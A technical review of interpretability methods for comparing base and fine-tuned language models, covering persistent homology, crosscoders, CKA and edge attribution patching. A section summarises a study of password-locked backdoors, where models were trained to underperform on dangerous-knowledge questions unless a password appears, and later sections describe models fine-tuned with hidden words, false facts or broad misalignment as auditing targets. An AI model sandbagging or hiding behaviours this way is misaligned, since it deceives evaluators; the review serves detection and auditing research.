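The clouds in the Malhotra study have far fewer points than dimensions, as the theorem requires, but they lack the measurement noise it assumes, because a model gives the same representation each time it processes the same prompt. The nearest equivalent is variation unrelated to the structure of interest, such as differences in topic or wording. This variation is usually concentrated in some directions, which makes the problem milder than in the theorem, but the high entropy values suggest that the problem remains.

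Fine-tuning can mislead a before-and-after comparison by changing the amount of irrelevant variation. Suppose the base model contains the square with 100 added to every squared distance, and fine-tuning reduces that added amount to 1. The loop's persistence rises from 0.05 to 0.32. A study would report that a loop had emerged, although the loop was present in both models and only the variation hiding it had shrunk.

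### Two proposed remedies

Hiraoka and colleagues suggest reducing the data to a few principal components and normalising the coordinates before calculating the diagram. They prove that the error then stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows, though it may still be large. They also show that, with enough dimensions, the reduced data give nearly the same diagram as pure noise put through the same procedure.

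This remedy also brings back the projection that persistent homology was supposed to avoid. The researcher must choose how many components to keep and, when comparing two models, which model determines them. Damrich and colleagues object that the right number of components is rarely known in practice, and found that the method performed worse than their own.

Their alternative keeps the full space but replaces straight-line distance with a measure of how easily a random walk gets from one point to another. The walk follows links between each point and its nearest neighbours. One such measure, effective resistance, is based on the average number of steps in a round trip. Two points in the same well-connected region are close by this measure, and one stray link across a circle hardly matters because the walk can take many routes.

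On five artificial shapes with 1,000 points each, random-walk distances generally found the true loops at higher noise levels than other methods did. The exception was the torus, where effective resistance only matched ordinary distance, and diffusion distance, another random-walk measure, did poorly. Both random-walk distances improved with more points. Damrich and colleagues also tested six single-cell gene datasets known to contain cycles. In data on the malaria parasite, both random-walk distances recovered the two expected cycles, which the standard distance for those data missed.

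These comparisons used the best settings for each method, which a researcher couldn't identify without already knowing the answer. The remedy also hasn't been proven to work in general, and the good results with 1,000 points may not carry over to 160. The method is useful for fine-tuning studies because doubling every distance in a cloud leaves each point's nearest neighbours, and so the result, unchanged. It is less suited to detecting a split into separate pieces, because if no links join two groups, a random walk can't move between them and the distance is undefined. Damrich and colleagues tested it only on loops and enclosed cavities.

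### A backdoor signature

The 41 summary numbers come from *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026). To study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that depend on a trigger, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. They report that the locked state, without the password, shows the same "topological compression" as prompts with hidden malicious instructions. The term means that there are fewer loops, and that these form at larger distances and last longer.

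The results vary more across models and layers than that summary suggests. The locked state had fewer loops in nine of the ten combinations of model and layer. In LLaMA3, its loops also formed at larger distances in all five layers. In Mistral, they formed at larger distances only in the first two layers measured and at smaller distances in the other three, with the largest difference in the last.

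The comparison is also between two kinds of prompt in one fine-tuned model, not between a model before and after fine-tuning. The password changes the text, so some of the difference could already exist in the base model. Running both kinds of prompt through the base model would show how much. An auditor looking for a backdoor could not collect the unlocked representations without the password.

Persistent homology may not be necessary for detection. On the prompts with hidden instructions, a simple linear classifier reached at least 99.5% accuracy in every layer tested. Fay and colleagues present their method as a way to describe the difference, and the diagrams provide a description that a classifier's accuracy does not.

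### TopoTuner measures weights

Erol and colleagues apply persistent homology to a model's weights. They treat each row of an attention matrix as a point, use distances based on angles, and record only connected pieces. They define a matrix's drift as the Wasserstein distance between its persistence diagrams before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning a model on school mathematics problems, they find the matrices with the most drift and freeze them when training the same model on other tasks.

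This was more accurate than LoRA in seven of nine combinations of model and task, but by less than half a percentage point in five of those seven. It was also about 5.5% faster on average. The drift scores may therefore be useful for choosing what to train.

The scores are indirect evidence about representations. In an attention layer, one can rotate the value matrix's output within each head and undo the rotation in the output matrix that follows. The model then computes exactly what it did before, but the rows of the value matrix and the angles between them have changed. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a pure rotation of this kind, but some of the measured drift could still have no effect on any later representation.

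Erol and colleagues also find that drift is largest in the first of six epochs (passes through the training data), at least in the early layers of the LLaMA model they plot. Their learning-rate schedule has a short warm-up followed by a cosine decay, so about 30% of the total learning rate falls in the first epoch, compared with 17% if it were spread evenly. They propose stopping training once drift levels off, but under this schedule drift would tend to level off even if the model still had more to learn.

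## When a learned dictionary invents differences between two models

A crosscoder describes the representations of two models as combinations of the same set of concepts. It can support the claim that a concept exists in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model, which is more specific than what a Mapper graph or a persistence diagram can support. Minder and colleagues checked thousands of such claims about Gemma 2 2B and found that most were artefacts of the crosscoder's training objective.

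### One dictionary, two decoders

The crosscoder is a form of sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's representation as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, ideally stands for one concept. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to two models at once.

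For each input x, the crosscoder reads the base model's representation h_base and the chat model's representation h_chat. It computes one activation f_j(x) for each latent j, and most of these are zero. Two decoders then use the same activations to rebuild the two representations, each with its own directions d and a constant vector c:

ĥ_base(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,base + c_base

ĥ_chat(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,chat + c_chat

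Training minimises the squared error of both reconstructions plus a penalty, known as an L1 penalty, that keeps most activations at zero:

λ Σ_j f_j(x) (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

Because both models share the activations, any difference between them has to appear in the decoders. If a latent's base direction has length zero, the latent contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction. The relative-norm score measures this:

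Δ_j = ½ · (1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖))

The score is 0.5 when the two directions are equally long and 1 when the base direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues label a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, "base-only" if it scores at most 0.1 and "shared" if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

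Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' scores fell into three distinct groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious interpretation, and the researchers described the results as very preliminary.

The clean division of latents into three groups depends on the form of the penalty. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents do not appear if the penalty uses the combined length of the two directions, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). Under that version, the penalty for a shared latent with two directions of length 1 is 1.41, less than the total of 2 for two separate latents. Under the crosscoder's version, the penalty is 2 either way, so sharing a concept does not reduce it.

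### Shrinkage and decoupling

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model. In one, called complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model, and the penalty removes it entirely from the base decoder.

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's representation and the same vector at length 0.3 to the base model's. Let the latent's activation be 1 and λ be 0.6. If the base direction has length b, its share of the loss is

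(0.3 − b)² + 0.6b = 0.09 + b²

which is smallest at b = 0. The same calculation for the chat direction gives a length of 0.7. The latent scores a perfect 1, although the concept is present in the base model at 30% of its strength in the chat model. It has simply moved into the base model's reconstruction error, the part of the representation that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reproduce the concept in the base model, but with a different latent. Suppose a concept has the same direction of length 1 in both models, and consider 100 inputs. The concept is active in both models on 80 of them, only in the chat model on 10 and only in the base model on the other 10. Two dictionaries reconstruct all this equally well:

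| Dictionary | Latents | Penalty, divided by λ | Active latents, added up over the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | One shared, one chat-only, one base-only | 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180 | 100 |
| Decoupled | One chat-only, one base-only | 90 + 90 = 180 | 180 |

The penalties are equal, so training can produce the decoupled dictionary, which also uses one fewer entry. Its "chat-only" latent is active on 90 inputs, but the base model lacks the concept on only 10 of them.

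The last column suggests fixing this by limiting the number of active latents instead of penalising their size. BatchTopK ranks the activations in each batch of inputs, weighted by the lengths of their latents' directions, then keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero. The accurate dictionary then has an advantage because it needs fewer active latents. BatchTopK also doesn't penalise length directly, which removes the pressure that causes complete shrinkage.

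### Latent scaling

To find out how many chat-only latents were false, Minder and colleagues went back to the models' representations. Their check, latent scaling, takes a latent's chat direction and finds the multiple β that best explains the base model's representations, by minimising

Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j,chat − h_base(x_i)‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

β_base = Σ_i f_j(x_i) (d_j,chat · h_base(x_i)) / (‖d_j,chat‖² Σ_i f_j(x_i)²)

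The same calculation with h_chat gives β_chat. The ratio β_base/β_chat should be near 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and near 1 for a concept equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3, which is the concept's true relative strength in the base model.

Two further ratios show which fault occurred. The error ratio replaces each representation with what remains of it after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. The reconstruction ratio replaces it with the crosscoder's reconstruction. For the examples above, they come out as follows:

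| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept found only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent "chat-specific" if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. They don't require exact zeros because even a genuinely new direction can overlap a little with directions the base model already uses.

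### How many latents were false

They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active at a time. They classified 3,176 latents as chat-only in the L1 crosscoder and 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. They repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models and two models with narrower training, one in medicine and one in reasoning. In the next table, a latent counts as false if latent scaling gave it a ratio above 0.6.

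| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | – |

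The share of false latents depends heavily on the cut-off. For Gemma, about 94% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents would count as false with a cut-off of 0.4, but at most 6% would with a cut-off of 0.8. The comparison between the two crosscoders is more robust, because BatchTopK did better than L1 at every cut-off tested. For example, only 13 of the 3,176 L1 latents had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 of the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents.

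They also found this fault in an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same two models for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Many of its 265 chat-only latents had high error ratios, a sign of complete shrinkage.

The genuine latents are often easy to interpret. One of the BatchTopK latents responds to personal questions, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user or to requests for harmful instructions. When the researchers strengthened the harmful-instructions latent and asked the chat model how to make cheese, it refused, citing safety precautions, and then gave some general information.

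### Do the latents account for the chat model's behaviour?

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have little effect on what the model writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's representation, added the chat directions of selected latents, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's across 512 conversations.

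They took the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents and the same number of top-scoring latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, and split each set in half by relative-norm score. For BatchTopK, adding the top half reduced the gap by 50% over the first nine tokens measured, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse.

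When the same L1 latents were ranked by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK's top half over those nine tokens. So the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but the relative-norm score didn't identify them.

The 50% figure measures the effect of the top half of the BatchTopK set, which contains 1,588 latents, not just the 134 chat-only ones. More than nine in ten of the 1,588 scored too low for that label. The result therefore supports using the score to rank latents more than it supports the 0.9 threshold. Latents that add longer vectors might also close more of the gap just because they change the representation more. Comparing sets that change the representation by the same total amount could rule this out.

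Chat models use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on these markers. The researchers also tried a much simpler intervention that needed no dictionary. They used the chat model's full representation at the markers and the base model's everywhere else. This closed the gap as much as the most chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly more.

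Both crosscoders also missed much of the gap. Using all the latents closed 78% of it over the first nine tokens but only 59% over full responses, where the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more. So an auditor who reads only the dictionary could miss about half of what matters in a long answer. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they studied only the middle layers of small models and looked mainly at chat-only latents.

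### New concepts or old ones used differently

A latent that passes latent scaling may still not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an existing one that has become active on different inputs. Their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs were active mostly in different contexts. In those cases, the two models seem to represent a concept the same way but use it on different text.

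Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had reached a similar explanation after noticing that their crosscoders repeatedly learned almost equal numbers of latents exclusive to the base model and to the fine-tuned model. That would be a strange coincidence if fine-tuning mostly added concepts. They built artificial data in which both models had the same concepts but often activated them on different inputs. The crosscoder represented concepts that were rarely active in both models at once as exclusive, in equal numbers on each side. They caution that this only partly explains the symmetry in real models, and that exclusive latents may reflect superficial differences in representation.

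Fine-tuning can also change a concept's direction without changing its meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that dictionary methods can't currently distinguish new concepts from rotated ones, and recommends treating exclusive latents as hypotheses. Latent scaling doesn't solve this because it searches the base model only along the chat direction. If fine-tuning rotated a concept by 90 degrees, the ratio would be about zero and the concept would look new.

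*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a check that allows for rotation. Jiralerspong and Bricken fit a linear map from one model's representations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and use this map to translate a latent's direction. They then add the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated direction to the second's, and ask a language model to rate how similar the resulting behaviour is. If the two models behave alike, the latent probably isn't exclusive to one of them. They designed the check for models with different architectures, but a fine-tuning study could use it too.

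### Why narrow fine-tuning is harder

BatchTopK found no exclusive latents in the medical and reasoning models. Fine-tuning may have added no concepts, but BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. BatchTopK selects this latent over an exclusive one that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model, even though the exclusive latent is more important to that model.

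Reserving part of the dictionary for exclusive latents reduces this bias but can produce false exclusive latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this approach on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. Their version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually with more false positives, some of which were shared concepts labelled exclusive. They consider this trade-off worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous concept is worse than checking a harmless one. But the user chooses the number of exclusive latents in this design, so that number isn't evidence of how much two models differ.

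Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapt the method to narrow fine-tuning, which may change a model's behaviour a lot while barely changing its representations. Such small changes contribute little to the reconstruction error, so a standard crosscoder spends its active latents on common shared concepts. Delta-Crosscoder makes three changes:

- It reserves 80% of the dictionary for non-shared latents, but allows fewer of them to be active at once.
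- It adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' representations, which only the non-shared latents can help to predict.
- It includes texts likely to bring out the difference. The researchers collected 200,000 prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the results.

If W_ft and W_base are the two decoders and z is the list of activations for the non-shared latents, the added term is

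‖(h_ft − h_base) − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

### Ten models with known changes

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave in particular ways. Two had learned false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. One gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and another had come to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers. The other six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and had become misaligned more generally.

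For each model, they selected the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms and tested them by steering. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a latent's direction in the model's representation as the model generates text. They asked open questions such as "What's on your mind?" and looked for the trained behaviour.

Steering with the baking latent made the fine-tuned model talk about oven temperatures unprompted and made the base model endorse the 450°F claim, which it normally rejects. In the models trained on harmful advice, one latent raised or lowered the rate of misaligned answers and another controlled refusals. Steering did not make the "gold" model reveal its word, but the texts that most strongly activated one of its latents were full of references to gold. The results for the cat preference were weak. On open questions, steering made the base model talk more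 about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

Steering is much better evidence than a label based on vector length. Latents with less extreme scores had no such effect, which makes it less likely that just any strong intervention would produce it. But steering still doesn't show that fine-tuning created the concept. Kassem and colleagues interpret the base model's response as a sign that the capability was already there but normally inactive. If that is right, fine-tuning made an existing concept easier to trigger.

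The paper reports that Delta-Crosscoder found a latent tied to the trained behaviour in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed, succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each, though an earlier passage in the paper lists five successes for one of them. The paper calls the resulting rates of 0%, 40% and 60% "false positive" rates, but they are miss rates, because they count the models in which a method found nothing useful.

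A false-positive rate in the usual sense would count the selected latents that have no effect. The paper reports that in most settings only the top latent of the three was responsible for the behaviour and the other two had no systematic effect, so up to two thirds of the selected latents in those settings could be false positives. This would be a serious problem for a study that reported the latents as changes in the model without testing them, but not for an auditor who steers with all three.

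A dictionary is not always necessary. The Activation Difference Lens directly examines the differences between the models' activations. It did about as well at revealing what most of the models had learned, and better on the cat preference, but it relies on an AI agent that can question the model repeatedly. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model that describes behavioural differences in plain language performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

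### The test on two identical models

A method built to find small differences might find them where none exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A latent's relative norm is the length of its decoder vector for one model divided by the sum of its decoder vector lengths for both, so 0.5 means the lengths are equal. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering test.

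Few comparisons of models include this valuable control, but the margin between the identical models and the fine-tuned ones is smaller than it sounds. In a test on two of the fine-tuned models, the most extreme latent had a relative norm of "52.5", presumably a percentage, which the paper describes as comparable to its usual results. At 0.525, one direction is about 11% longer than the other, compared with at most about 3% for the identical models. On the scale that Minder and colleagues use, such a latent would score about 0.55 and count as shared. The relative norm can help to choose which latents to test, but the evidence that they matter comes from steering.

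Identical models are also an easy test. When they read the same text, the difference that the added loss term has to predict is exactly zero, but any real fine-tuning changes the representations in many ways unrelated to the behaviour being studied. A harder test would compare two copies fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different seeds.

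## Whether the layers that change most are the ones that matter

Steering tests one concept at a time, but many studies of fine-tuning compare whole layers. They compute a similarity score for each layer of the model before and after fine-tuning, and infer that the layers that differ most hold what the model learned. This inference is sound only if the score tracks differences that affect the model's answers and the most changed layers are the ones that produce those answers, and either assumption can fail.

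### Representational similarity analysis and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two models without matching up their coordinates. Merchant and colleagues applied it to BERT as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the representations of 5,000 tokens at a given layer.
2. In each model, compute the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens. This gives one table per model.
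3. Compute the correlation between the two tables.

Linear CKA follows the same idea with dot products. Let X and Y hold the two models' representations, with one row per input, after subtracting the average row from each. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* explains, this amounts to writing out each model's table of dot products between inputs and measuring how well the two tables align.

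For example, suppose four inputs are at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A later layer outputs "yes" when the horizontal coordinate is positive, and it stays the same while the square changes.

| Change to the square | CKA with the original | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Doubled in size | 1 | None |
| Stretched threefold horizontally | 0.78 | None |
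| Top right corner moved to (9, 9) | 0.56 | None |
| The two right-hand corners swapped | 0.50 | None |

Only the rotation changes the answers, and neither CKA nor RSA detects it. Adding the same vector to every representation changes the cosines RSA uses but doesn't affect CKA, which subtracts the average.

### How a few points can move CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when two sets of representations are identical except that some of the points have moved. If a single point out of n moves further and further away, CKA approaches

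(1 / (n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / average squared length) · √D

where x is the point's original position and D is the effective number of dimensions the cloud occupies. For the square, this gives 0.47. For one tweet of typical length among the 3,057 in the offensive-tweet study, it gives at most about 0.01, although the other 3,056 tweets haven't moved relative to one another.

The point has to move a long way for this to happen. LayerNorm limits the length of the vectors in RoBERTa's final layer, so one tweet probably couldn't move that far. Moving a whole group is more realistic. Davari and colleagues generated 20,000 points in two separate 1,000-dimensional cubes, then slid one cube away from the other. No point moved relative to the others in its own cube, and the cubes stayed separate, but CKA soon dropped below 0.2. Training a classifier pushes classes apart in much the same way, so a low CKA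 after fine-tuning may only mean that two existing groups moved further apart.

Davari and colleagues also retrained an image classifier to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all its layers look alike, or all look different, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.4–85.5%. This took deliberate optimisation, and they say the problematic cases may never arise in many applications. They recommend using several similarity measures together.

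It is less clear which measures to add. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) ranked measures by how well they tracked differences in models' behaviour, and the Procrustes distance did well on most of the tests. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* found that no measure was consistently best across the studies it reviewed.

### Freezing and removing layers of BERT

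Early studies of fine-tuned BERT models found most of the change near the output. Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer version on three tasks. After training to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), even the second-to-last layer scored 0.84 for similarity to the base model, measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA). After training to find answers in a passage (SQuAD), the model stayed close to the base model through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. Training to parse sentences changed the model from layer 4 or 5 onwards.

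RSA can't show whether such changes matter, so the study also froze the lower layers and trained only the rest. Performance on MNLI held up unless even the last two layers were frozen. On SQuAD, it dropped significantly when three or fewer layers could change. Performance on grammar parsing dropped with fewer layers frozen, as the RSA results would suggest.

Freezing the lower layers shows that they did not need to change, but not that the upper layers had to, because nobody froze the top of the model and trained the bottom. A second experiment suggests that the location of the changes is partly flexible. When Merchant and colleagues removed the upper layers before fine-tuning, three to six layers were enough to come close to the full model's performance on MNLI and SQuAD. The lower layers can therefore learn these tasks when the upper layers are missing. They may change little in the full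 model because the training signal is weaker that far from the output.

Changes to earlier layers also affect the representations at layers near the output. If fine-tuning altered only layer 3, the representations at layers 4 to 12 would usually differ from the base model's too. A low similarity score at layer 12 is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning changed layer 12's own weights.

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, found that in RoBERTa and ALBERT models fine-tuned on 12 tasks, the later layers looked unlike any layer of the base model but much like one another. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on Yelp reviews, then removed the top four of its 12 layers and passed layer 8's output straight to the classifier. Without further training, the score fell only from 96.1 to 95.5. A new classifier trained on the base model's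 representations did much worse, so fine-tuning the layers below the classifier had mattered, even though the top four were nearly dispensable. The pattern didn't hold for ELECTRA, which has a different pretraining task and performed very poorly after losing almost any number of layers.

Some evidence also suggests that similarity scores track something useful. In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on each layer of BERT and GPT-2. Layers with lower CKA between the base and fine-tuned models had larger gaps in classifier accuracy. Both differences tend to grow towards the output, however, so depth alone could produce the correlation. The study also computed CKA from 100 sentences and 768 dimensions. At that ratio, unrelated random data would score about 0.88, so such scores need calibration or the debiased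 version that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends.

### Edge attribution patching

To test whether the layers that change most also matter most, researchers need to measure importance separately from change. Activation patching is the most direct way to do this. It treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, MLP layers, the input and the output, and the edges carry each node's output to later nodes. A researcher runs the model on a normal prompt, replaces the signal on one edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and measures how much worse the answer gets. Each edge needs its own run, which is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of edges.

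Edge attribution patching estimates the same effects for all edges at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced it:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and on the corrupted one, and record the signal on every edge.
2. Choose a number L that measures success, such as the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong answer.
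3. Run one backward pass to find the gradient, which is how fast L changes as the signal on each edge changes slightly.
4. For each edge, multiply the gradient by the difference between the two signals:

estimated effect = (corrupted signal − normal signal) · gradient of L

5. Average over many prompts and rank the edges by absolute value.

The estimate assumes that L changes linearly between the normal and the corrupted signal. If L is the square of a signal e, and corruption moves e from 1 to 0, L drops by 1 but the estimate is 2. The error is worse when a signal is stronger than necessary. If L stops rising once e reaches 1, and e is normally 3, the gradient is zero and the edge looks useless, though removing it would ruin the answer.

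On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects and were about twice as large on average. The method still did about as well as slower methods, or better, at recovering the edges found in earlier manual analyses. It seems more reliable for picking out a set of important edges than for scoring any one of them.

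### Comparing change with importance in four models

The most direct test of the relationship is *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (September 2026). In it, Li, Sen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, using two datasets for each of three tasks: Yelp and SST-2 for classifying sentiment, SQuAD and CoQA for answering questions, and KDE4 and Tatoeba for translating English into French.

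They measured change in three ways. The first compared attention, the weights each head gives to the current and earlier tokens. If a head gives token j weight a_j in the base model and b_j in the fine-tuned one, the change is the KL divergence, Σ a_j log(a_j / b_j), averaged over positions, prompts and heads. The second was the logit lens, which feeds each layer's representation directly to the model's output stage to test how good the resulting answer is. The third was CKA.

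Attention changed throughout the models, but the pattern varied by model and task. The logit lens showed improvement mainly in later layers, and CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of each model. The average attention change was 7–10 in Llama-3.2-1B but below about 1 in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues link this difference to model size, but they also trained the larger model for fewer passes through the data on most tasks.

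To measure each layer's importance, the researchers applied edge attribution patching to the fine-tuned models. They corrupted the prompts by masking the sentiment words, the answer or the whole English sentence. They then kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up the scores in each layer. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, and many layers had almost none. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones.

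They then checked the 400 edges with real activation patching. The table shows the percentage drop in performance after corrupting those edges, then the average drop after corrupting 400 random edges, over 20 draws.

| Model | Sentiment (Yelp) | Questions (SQuAD) | Translation (KDE4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85 / 61 | 80 / 55 | 80 / 67 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 83 / 59 | 82 / 55 | 84 / 56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81 / 61 | 86 / 52 | 82 / 44 |
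| Llama-2-7B | 81 / 58 | 84 / 52 | 79 / 54 |

The selected edges did more damage every time, by 26 points on average. This largely rules out the possibility that the straight-line estimate picked edges at random.

The damage from random edges is surprisingly large, though. Llama-2-7B has more than 500,000 possible links between attention heads alone, so 400 random edges would usually include none of the top 400. Li and colleagues also report that the model keeps at least 90% of its performance when every edge outside the top 400 is set to zero, so it is hard to see why corrupting only 400 of those edges would reduce performance by more than half. Corrupted signals may do much more harm than missing ones, or the patching may disturb more of the model than intended.

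The choice of corruption also affects the edge rankings. When another filler word replaced the mask in GPT-2 Small, the rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.71–0.72. That is fairly good agreement over all edges, but the top 400 could still differ noticeably.

### What the mismatch does and doesn't establish

Li and colleagues conclude that how much a layer changes is only weakly correlated with its causal importance. Their charts support a mismatch, but they give no correlation coefficient. Instead, they compare how widely importance and attention change are spread across layers, using an entropy scaled from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (spread evenly). Importance was more concentrated than attention change in every case, with entropies of 0.40–0.74.

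Entropy measures how concentrated a quantity is across layers, but it doesn't identify the layers where it is concentrated. Suppose a four-layer model has 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of its attention change in successive layers, and 1%, 4%, 15% and 80% of its importance. The entropies are 0.92 and 0.46, yet the layers rank in the same order for both change and importance. A rank correlation between change and importance across layers, computed for each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, would measure the mismatch directly.

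Edge attribution patching also doesn't separate the edges that fine-tuning changed from those that work exactly as they did before, because it finds whichever edges the fine-tuned model relies on. An early layer that detects the word "tedious" may be essential to classifying a film review without having changed at all. Studies of fine-tuning usually aim to find which changes improved the model, and this requires moving parts between the base and fine-tuned models, for example by restoring one layer's original weights and measuring how much accuracy falls. Todd and colleagues did something similar when they copied directions from a fine-tuned model into its base.

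Li and colleagues ran one experiment that changed the training itself. Fine-tuning on one task usually made the models worse at unrelated tasks, and more so when the two tasks shared more of their important components. When the researchers froze the shared components and repeated the training, performance on the other task was better than with full fine-tuning in all nine cases tested, by 2% to 84%. They made no other comparison, however, and freezing random components might bring some of the same benefit, because freezing any sizeable part of a model limits how far it can drift.

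The largest of the four models has 7 billion parameters, and all three tasks have short, well-defined answers, so the results may not extend to much larger models or to training that changes how a model reasons.

### Large changes with small effects

Geometry can change a great deal without much change in performance. Yavas and colleagues tested this with representations of words in context, using a similarity threshold to decide whether a word such as "bass" has the same meaning in two sentences. They compared the original representations with four altered versions. They made one without training, by subtracting the average vector and removing the first principal component, which spreads the points more evenly over all directions. They made the other three by fine-tuning. Contrastive training pulls together words with the same type of meaning and pushes others apart, predictive training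 teaches the model to name the type, and pair training teaches it to compare two sentences.

| Representations | BERT: isotropy | BERT: accuracy | RoBERTa: isotropy | RoBERTa: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 63.2 | 0.40 | 61.2 |
| First component removed | 0.98 | 63.6 | 0.97 | 63.2 |
| Contrastive training | 0.92 | 64.7 | 0.90 | 64.8 |
| Predictive training | 0.55 | 64.0 | 0.70 | 65.2 |
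| Pair training | 0.68 | 62.9 | 0.46 | 61.2 |

Removing one component raised BERT's isotropy from 0.58 to nearly the maximum of 1, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. Predictive training slightly lowered BERT's isotropy but improved accuracy by twice as much.

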